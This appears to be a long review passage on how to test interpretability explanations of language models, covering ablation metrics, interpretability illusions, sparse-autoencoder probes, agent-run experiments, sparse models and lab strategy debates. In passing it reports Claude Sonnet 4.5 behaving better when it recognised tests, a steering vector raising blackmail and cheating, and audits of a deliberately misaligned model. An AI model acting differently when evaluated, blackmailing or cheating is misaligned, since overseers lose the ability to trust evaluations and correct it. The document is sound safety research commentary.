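Let F(X) be the average score, such as the logit difference, when the parts in X run normally and researchers ablate everything else. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and M∖C is the model without the circuit. In the notation of the name-task study, the first two tests that Barez and colleagues recommend are

sufficiency = F(C) / F(M)

necessity = 1 − F(M∖C) / F(M)

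Sufficiency is faithfulness expressed as a ratio. Barez and colleagues advise also running both tests on random sets of parts of the same size, because ablating any large set may destroy the behaviour.

In these formulas, a score of 0 means the behaviour is absent. If a model with every part ablated still scores 1 and the full model scores 3, an empty circuit gets a sufficiency of 33%. Subtracting the fully ablated model's score from both scores first avoids this.

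### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can pass both tests and still leave out a backup. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of parts, K, from the circuit and from the model, and compared what was left:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A complete circuit keeps this small for every K inside it. To check whether a part v belongs in the circuit, they used

minimality score of v = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

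In a minimal circuit, every part has a high score for at least one choice of K.

Suppose head E detects the repeated name, head A copies the other name to the output, and head B copies it only when A is missing. Researchers find E and A but not B, and measure these invented logit differences:

| What runs normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 |
| Circuit (E and A) | 2.9 |
| Full model without E and A | 0 |
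| Full model without A | 2.7 |
| Circuit without A | 0 |

Sufficiency is 2.9/3.0, or 97%. Necessity is 100%, because B also depends on E and fails when the researchers remove the circuit. But with K = {A}, incompleteness is 2.7, nearly the whole effect.

If the researchers add B, the circuit without A might score 2.6, which reduces the gap to 0.1. Removing B while A is running changes nothing, so a minimality test that removes only B would wrongly exclude it. When A has been removed, removing B as well lowers the score from 2.6 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit.

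Testing completeness fully is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead searched for the worst cases, building each set by adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They found similarly large gaps in the published circuit and in the smaller one that lacked the backup heads. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them.

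### Averages and the choice of ablation

All the scores so far are averages, which can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so the sufficiency is 100%, although the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute error across prompts reveals this failure.

In one test by Rai and colleagues on GPT-2's name task, a circuit had faithfulness scores of 0.33, 0.18 and −0.18 on three variants of the prompts. The average, 0.11, hides that on the third variant the circuit favours the wrong name more than the baseline does.

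Barez and colleagues suggest reporting coverage, which is the share of prompts on which ablating the parts changes the score by at least some chosen amount. For paraphrases of the same prompt, they suggest

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (average squared effect)

averaged over prompts. If ablation changes the score by 3 on one paraphrase and 1 on another, the variance is 1, the average squared effect is 5, and the consistency is 0.8. If the effects are 2 and −2, it is 0.

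The choice of ablation can change the score even more. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score when a name repeats and 8 when no name does, and a researcher wants to explain prompts in which a name always repeats:

| Replacement for the head's output | Drop in the score |
|---|---|
| Zero | 10 |
| Average over prompts with a repeated name | 0 |
| Average over prompts with three unrelated names | 2 |

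Only the last option, which Wang and colleagues used, isolates the effect of the repetition. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results. A reviewer needs to know what information each ablation removed, since different scores under two ablations don't necessarily refute an explanation.

### Directions that work through dormant pathways

Many explanations concern a single direction in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction so that patching along it alone produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

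Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output equals x. The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output.

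The team then looked for this in GPT-2 small's name task. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names in an MLP layer that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can vary without any effect. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream:

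| What the team patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it cut the logit difference by almost half. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminated most of that effect.

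In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, objected that the removal test also rejects the correct answer in the toy network. The third unit carries the input, but part of its direction counts as disconnected because a change in the third unit can cancel one in the second. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also think a method that flips only 4.2% of answers has found nothing, since their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as about 85% on a reasoning task.

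The first objection is right about the test, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary. The second is less convincing because several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half can matter even if it flips few answers on its own. The best evidence that the MLP direction is misleading is the −8% result for the whole layer, which doesn't depend on the disputed test.

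Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They proved that, when the patched change is small,

effect of a direction + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole activation

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. If the sum held exactly for the MLP layer, the rest would have an effect of about −55%. The larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

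They trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction, because DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of the full replacement brought the two effects close together. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in the table needs a caveat, because its effect exceeds that of patching the whole stream by 17 percentage points. It is still a much better candidate than the MLP direction, since patching the whole residual stream also changes the answer.

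### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that how well an edit changes a fact is essentially unrelated to where causal tracing locates that fact in the model, although one would expect edits to work best where the fact is stored. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to find the layers that carry a fact. Two popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, successfully changed facts by editing layers 4 to 9, although tracing often pointed to other layers. The finding held across several models, datasets, editing methods and ways of localising facts.

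Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation. ROME adds a rank-one term, u vᵀ, to a weight matrix, and they showed that this is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Poor editing results also don't prove that the tracing was wrong.

### Random networks

Researchers often score a learned feature by how well a language model's description of it predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such scores fail to separate trained models from ones with random weights.

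This is probably because a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find a describable feature for a common word even if the network hasn't learned to do anything with that word. This weakens any claim that rests only on how well people or models can describe features. Causal tests of a learned ability are less vulnerable to this problem. For example, a random network can't name state capitals, so no feature in it could change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

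A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features that make them up. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### Comparison with simpler methods

An accurate explanation may add nothing useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that the training set didn't contain. They expected the autoencoders' features to have an advantage on the new datasets, because a classifier that uses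 only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

They found the opposite. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations almost always ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, scoring 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the ordinary probe on new data, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

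The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at telling the two classes apart, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected such differences before training the probes, so the linear probe also benefited.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on many more datasets. Adding autoencoders to a set of simple methods didn't consistently improve performance, and simple methods could find flaws in data about as well as autoencoders could. The LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how early gains from autoencoders repeatedly vanished once the researchers found a strong baseline.

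The DeepMind team deprioritised fundamental research on autoencoders, citing its own results, negative results from other groups and known faults such as absorption. Marks, who had helped run the hidden-objective audit, objected that the probing test doesn't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, because "harmful intent", as the people labelling the data understood it, may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had missed something important.

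Marks is right that this is a poor test of whether an explanation is true, but the result matters for deciding whether to use features in a monitor. Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features to exclude the irrelevant ones. That would help most when nobody can collect data that separates two possible causes of a model's answer, such as its estimate of what is correct and its estimate of what the user believes.

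### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Some researchers start from a proposed algorithm and then look for its variables inside the model. In causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the two can be mapped to each other so that corresponding interventions have corresponding results. Researchers swap the activations thought to hold a variable, make the same swap in the algorithm, and measure how often the outputs agree, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

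DAS allows only linear mappings, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. If every input has its own activation, a powerful enough mapping can work out the input, calculate the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that gives that answer, so the match can come from the mapping's computation rather than the network's.

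Experiments on a version of the name task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, showed that training can find such mappings. With an eight-layer nonlinear mapping, accuracy was close to 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear mapping, accuracy rose over the model's training, roughly in step with the model's own performance.

The nonlinear mappings failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data. Testing with new names is therefore a good check, although the theorem doesn't cover how a mapping performs on new data. Testing with random networks is another good check.

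*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) defends the approach, arguing that researchers have to decide which kinds of mapping count as evidence. At the time, no large pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. That makes linear mappings a reasonable starting point, but researchers have mostly looked for linear representations, so other kinds may have gone unnoticed. The character count that Gurnee and colleagues later found represented along a curve is a borderline case, because the curve lies within a six-dimensional linear subspace.

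Even with a restricted mapping, more than one algorithm may match the network. As Sutter and colleagues note, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that many algorithms can align with the same network. A good match is more convincing if the researcher has also tried plausible rival algorithms and they matched less well.

### Predictions, planted mechanisms and side effects

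A correct explanation should help people predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to develop it. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict 70% of replies correctly with an explanation and 65% without it, the explanation has added only 5 percentage points.

A correct prediction can still leave part of the mechanism unexplained. Repeating "Mary" in the prompt led GPT-2 small to make errors, as Wang and colleagues predicted, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the circuit analysis hadn't covered.

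Researchers can also test a method on models with a planted mechanism. For entangled behaviours, that mechanism should include either two triggers for the same behaviour or a backup, which most of the small test transformers lack. Running the method on models with nothing planted shows how often it reports a mechanism anyway.

Side effects show whether the parts are specific to the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define

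specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

where the sum includes the target. Suppose an ablation changes flattery by 0.4 and two other behaviours by 0.05 each. The specificity is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the researcher then tests how well the model tracks what the user believes, and this changes by 0.5, the specificity falls to 0.4. The score therefore depends on which behaviours the researcher tests, and it makes sense only if the effects are on comparable scales.

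### A checklist for entangled behaviours

For an explanation of sycophancy, a reviewer could ask whether the researchers did the following, in this order:

1. Choose the measure, the contrasting prompts and the ablation before the search, and keep some topics for testing. If the search used poems and code, the test might use medical questions.
2. Measure sufficiency and necessity, and compare them with random sets containing the same number of attention heads and MLP layers.
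3. Remove suspected backups together, then search for the sets on which the circuit and the model differ most.
4. Report results for each topic, each form of sycophancy and several paraphrases, including the prompts on which the explanation fails.
5. Repeat the main result with a second ablation, and say what information each one removes.
6. For a learned direction, patch the whole activation at the same place and explain any excess.
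7. Run the same method on a model with random weights, and test any learned mapping on new names and wordings.
8. Write down predictions for new conversations before running them, including some in which the model should resist the user.
9. Compare the explanation with a linear probe, a change to the prompt and a person's guess from reading a few replies.
10. Measure side effects on behaviours that probably share parts with sycophancy, such as following instructions, staying polite and tracking what the user believes, as well as on unrelated text.

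## Ways to scale the work

Working through that checklist takes a long time, even for one behaviour in one model. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that DeepMind's study of how Chinchilla picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer took months of intensive work. The study explained only part of that narrow behaviour. If a study of sycophancy takes as long, the developer may replace the model before the explanation is ready.

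Some researchers are trying to speed up the work by having AI agents run experiments, or by training models whose parts are easier to understand. Others describe a model's goals, plans or personas without explaining its parts. Researchers also disagree about whether a full explanation is worth pursuing.

### Agents that run the experiments

Software can already search for a circuit, but people have mostly had to work out by hand what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE to explain the parts automatically. It takes a circuit that has already been found, plus a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and studies one component at a time.

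One of their test circuits computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "a x x b", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. For the MLP layer, the agent's loop might go like this:

1. The agent writes and runs code to record the layer's activations, and sees that they are high on "x" and low on everything else.
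2. It proposes that the layer marks each "x".
3. It plans an intervention and predicts the result. If it replaces the layer's output at "a" with its output at an "x", the head should average three marks over four tokens, so the last answer should rise from 1/2 to 3/4.
4. If the answer doesn't change as predicted, the agent goes back to step 2 and takes the rejected hypothesis into account.

After studying every component, the agent assigns each one a role from a list of five and describes what the whole circuit does. It doesn't see the list until then, so it can't tailor its hypotheses to the available roles.

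Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. They knew the right answers because each transformer had been trained to follow a known program. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the models under test, also graded all the written descriptions. The team kept the lower of the two grades, partly to limit any bias the models had towards their own descriptions.

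| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores for role labels overstate the agents' ability. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same role, so an agent that always guessed that role would score 44%. Qwen labelled two thirds of the components correctly, but its descriptions were mostly wrong. The scores for the overall task may also be too high, because an agent can sometimes guess the task from the examples without learning anything about the circuit.

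Errors also add up in larger circuits. If an agent labels each component correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 9% chance of labelling every component of a ten-component circuit correctly. The circuits in this benchmark have fewer than two components on average.

The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed. More of the failures came during testing, when agents wrote incomplete plans, ran faulty code or never settled whether a hypothesis was true. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

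In a more realistic case, the team gave HyVE a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. These results are encouraging because nobody built the circuit for a test. But other researchers had already published an analysis of it, so some of the answers might have come from the agents' training data.

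### Memorised answers and lucky hypotheses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined the problem of memorised answers. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied six circuits that people had already explained, including two for the name task. In each round, it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

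The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But the same model did about as well when the team gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass, so on this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments added little. Claude also showed signs of having memorised the published findings on at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues, so it could score well even if its experiments were poor.

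The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They therefore propose testing whether components are interchangeable, which requires no published answer. If an agent says two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. This test can expose a false grouping, but two interchangeable heads could still share the same wrong description.

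A more basic worry is that an agent can produce a convincing account where there is nothing to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

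An agent that keeps revising its hypothesis until one passes a test can very quickly settle on a false explanation. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. If the agent tries up to ten unrelated false hypotheses and stops when one passes, it has about a 40% chance of ending up with a false explanation and a successful experiment to support it. A reader who sees only the final report wouldn't know about the failed attempts.

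*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a system that links every hypothesis to specific tests, numerical results and an audit trail, so a reviewer can count the rejected hypotheses. In HyVE, one agent proposes the hypothesis, designs the test and decides whether the hypothesis passed. It would also help to withhold some prompts from that agent and have a different agent use them to try to refute the final explanation.

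Agents make it cheap to describe parts one at a time. At 14.2 tool calls per part, describing the 26 heads of the name-task circuit would take about 370 calls. Describing the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs per token would take about 4 million, which a large company could probably afford. But entangled behaviours depend on interactions, and those neurons form about 41 billion pairs, so agents will still need a way to choose which combinations to test.

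Agents can also investigate a whole model without tracing a circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders beat baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (LessWrong, November 2026), tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. If so, developers could use a trusted model to study an untrusted one. But the weakest model in the HyVE tests struggled even with tiny circuits, so the trusted model would still need to be fairly good at research.

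### Models trained to be easier to read

Developers could train a model to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling a finished one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. The team removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left.

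In a model with so few connections, spreading a concept across many neurons would use up too many connections, because every later neuron that uses the concept would have to connect to each of those neurons. Training therefore favours neurons that do one thing and pass the result to a few others.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks based on Python code, then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do each task with every other part held at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well.

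One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit begins with two neurons in the first MLP layer, one that is active on any quotation mark and one that distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can follow every step, which is rarely possible with circuits from ordinary models.

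A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team hadn't found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks also have single-token answers and simple rules, much like the name task. Nobody knows whether flattery would have a readable circuit in such a model, or whether a model this small could flatter in a way worth studying.

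Even a perfect explanation of a sparse model might not apply to the dense model people use. The team therefore experimented with "bridges", small learned maps that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one at each layer. Training encourages the two models to be interchangeable partway through a computation. A researcher can then change a readable neuron in the sparse model, translate the change and see whether the dense model responds as expected. The early results were promising but limited to small models. As with transcoders, any information the map loses stays unexplained.

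In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledged some progress on inherently interpretable models but found no sign that they would become efficient enough for frontier use. Later work on image models gives some reason to hope for a more efficient version, because designers had introduced the changes that made Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 easier to read only to help deep networks learn. If similar changes work in language models, developers could get more readable neurons without giving up capability.

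Training a model to have sparse weights directly reduces the number of connections, which readable neurons alone wouldn't do. Even for subject–verb agreement in Llama, a faithful circuit of neurons needed roughly 100,000 connections.

### Explanations in terms of goals, plans and personas

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models, like the weather, are complex systems in which a huge number of weak, nonlinear connections produce patterns that no single part has. They recommend starting with those patterns, just as forecasters don't track individual molecules. They prefer representation engineering, which treats directions spread across many neurons as the basic units and uses them to read or change properties such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he is partly arguing for his own research.

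Researchers have explained behaviour at this level using GPT-4o's "toxic persona" and Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit". They did not have to resolve every part that produced the persona or the plan.

A coarse explanation is good enough if, once we know the coarse state, further details hardly improve our predictions:

P(behaviour | coarse state, details) ≈ P(behaviour | coarse state)

Suppose a model flatters users in 80% of conversations where a "wants to please" direction is active. If the rate is about 80% for both poems and code, knowing the topic doesn't improve the prediction, which supports the coarse explanation. If the rate is 95% for poems and 65% for code, something else also affects flattery, and a developer who relied on the average would underestimate how often the model flatters users about poems.

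The most useful result so far comes from an Anthropic safety audit that Google DeepMind uses as a model for its own approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team got this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The team could show that the original score was too favourable without explaining how the model recognises a test.

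But steering might have caused some of the misbehaviour, for example by making the model less careful in general. Google DeepMind says that a core difficulty with this kind of work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test. Steering with a direction of the same size for an unrelated concept is a useful control.

Coarse labels can also hide important differences. The "desperate" vector increased both blackmail and cheating, but this doesn't show that the two behaviours have the same cause in ordinary use. A developer who knows only that a direction works has little basis to predict when it will stop working.

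There may be useful units between a single feature and a whole persona. In a comment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, a reader named John described an experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of the 15 features specific to that training, 13 barely changed the model's predictions when removed individually. But removing each of three groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of removing the most influential single feature. That isn't very surprising, since a group has more features to remove, so a comparison with random groups of the same size would be more informative.

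### The dispute over full understanding

Until recently, the best-known interpretability teams mostly hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely or almost completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up this goal in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team wants its work to contribute within about ten years to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It was disappointed by progress towards full understanding and listed familiar obstacles, including superposition, self-repair and the errors of learned dictionaries. Newer models add another obstacle because much of their behaviour depends on long reasoning, tool use and conversations with many turns.

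The team now judges its research by proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and should indicate progress on a larger problem. Examples include finding a hidden goal and predicting which change to a prompt will stop a deceptive reply. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and try something more complicated only if these fail.

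The team adopted this policy because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful prompts, and concluded that autoencoders are mainly useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

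Google DeepMind concedes that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes that it should lie would do well on some benchmarks but miss strategic deception. The case for the pragmatic approach would look much weaker if its methods failed on each new generation of models, or if detailed explanations began to outperform simple methods on the same tasks.

Critics also worry that this policy could end work that improves understanding but not scores. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with methods that skip it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that people can rarely predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, would have struggled to explain the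 benefits of their theories in advance, especially before developing the theories.

Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves well because it is honest may look just like one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing at the problem from a few printed messages. Gao also argues that future models will differ from today's, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

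A later study by Shone and Dunlap supports the first reason. They examined "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. The treated models seemed from their answers to have lost the knowledge, but an analysis of their neurons suggested that most of the methods had only hidden it. However, the analysis fell far short of a full explanation of the model, so a pragmatist could reasonably cite this example too.

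Gao sees smaller and more faithful circuits as evidence that the ambitious approach is making progress. This view would be less plausible if sparse models continued to need hundreds of times more compute than dense ones, if their circuits became unreadable on harder tasks, or if readable circuits never helped anyone predict a new failure.

Anthropic had been the most prominent supporter of full understanding, but it has moved closer to DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at several levels of detail. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

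Developers currently catch a lot of bad behaviour by reading models' written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to build monitors that inspect activations. The team also spends more time investigating real incidents, where people want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

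The argument for this shift would be much weaker if monitors that read activations caught almost nothing that text monitors missed. Results so far are mixed. In the investigation of the security incidents, editing the transcripts gave clearer answers than reading the activations did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, go further than either lab. They argue that a model whose weights take up terabytes can't be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp, because if it could, developers could have built a much simpler model. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, from saliency maps for image models to sparse autoencoders, and recommend that the field receive fewer resources.

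A model's size is good evidence against a one-page explanation of the whole model, but weaker evidence against an explanation of one behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku spreads its character count over many attention heads, but a curve and a rotation describe much of how it uses that count. The objection about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more detail than a circuit does.

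Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent", which now looks too harsh. Both labs have since used model internals to investigate concerning behaviour in real models. But most of those successes relied on steering vectors and other partial methods, roughly as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. The best evidence against their view would be a detailed mechanism for an entangled behaviour that correctly predicted rare failures, and nobody has produced one yet.

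### Choosing a project now

The right approach depends mostly on what the researcher needs to know. Someone who wants to reduce sycophancy in a current model should probably start at the coarse level. A reasonable proxy task would be to reduce flattery on topics held out of the analysis without making the model worse at tracking what users believe. Changing the prompt, training a probe and steering can each take less than a day to try, and if one of them works, finding a circuit may not be worth the effort.

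Studying a model's individual components makes sense when two explanations fit all the behaviour a researcher can observe but would call for different fixes. For example, a model might agree with a user's false claim because it missed the error or because it noticed the error and deferred. If probes and steering can't distinguish these explanations, the researcher can trace the few components that should differ between them.

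Agents are most useful when a project involves hundreds of similar questions with clear tests, such as what each neuron in a shortlist contributes to flattery. They are poorly suited to deciding what counts as flattery, because nobody can easily check their answer. Before trusting the results, the researcher should test the agents on planted mechanisms and on a model with random weights, as with any other method.

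Weight-sparse models suit researchers who want to find out whether full understanding is possible and can wait for the answer. A good next project would be to study a behaviour slightly more complex than closing a quotation mark, preferably one that has a backup mechanism or two different triggers. Google DeepMind suggests limiting exploratory work of any kind to about two weeks, then looking for a proxy task that can test whether the insight is real.
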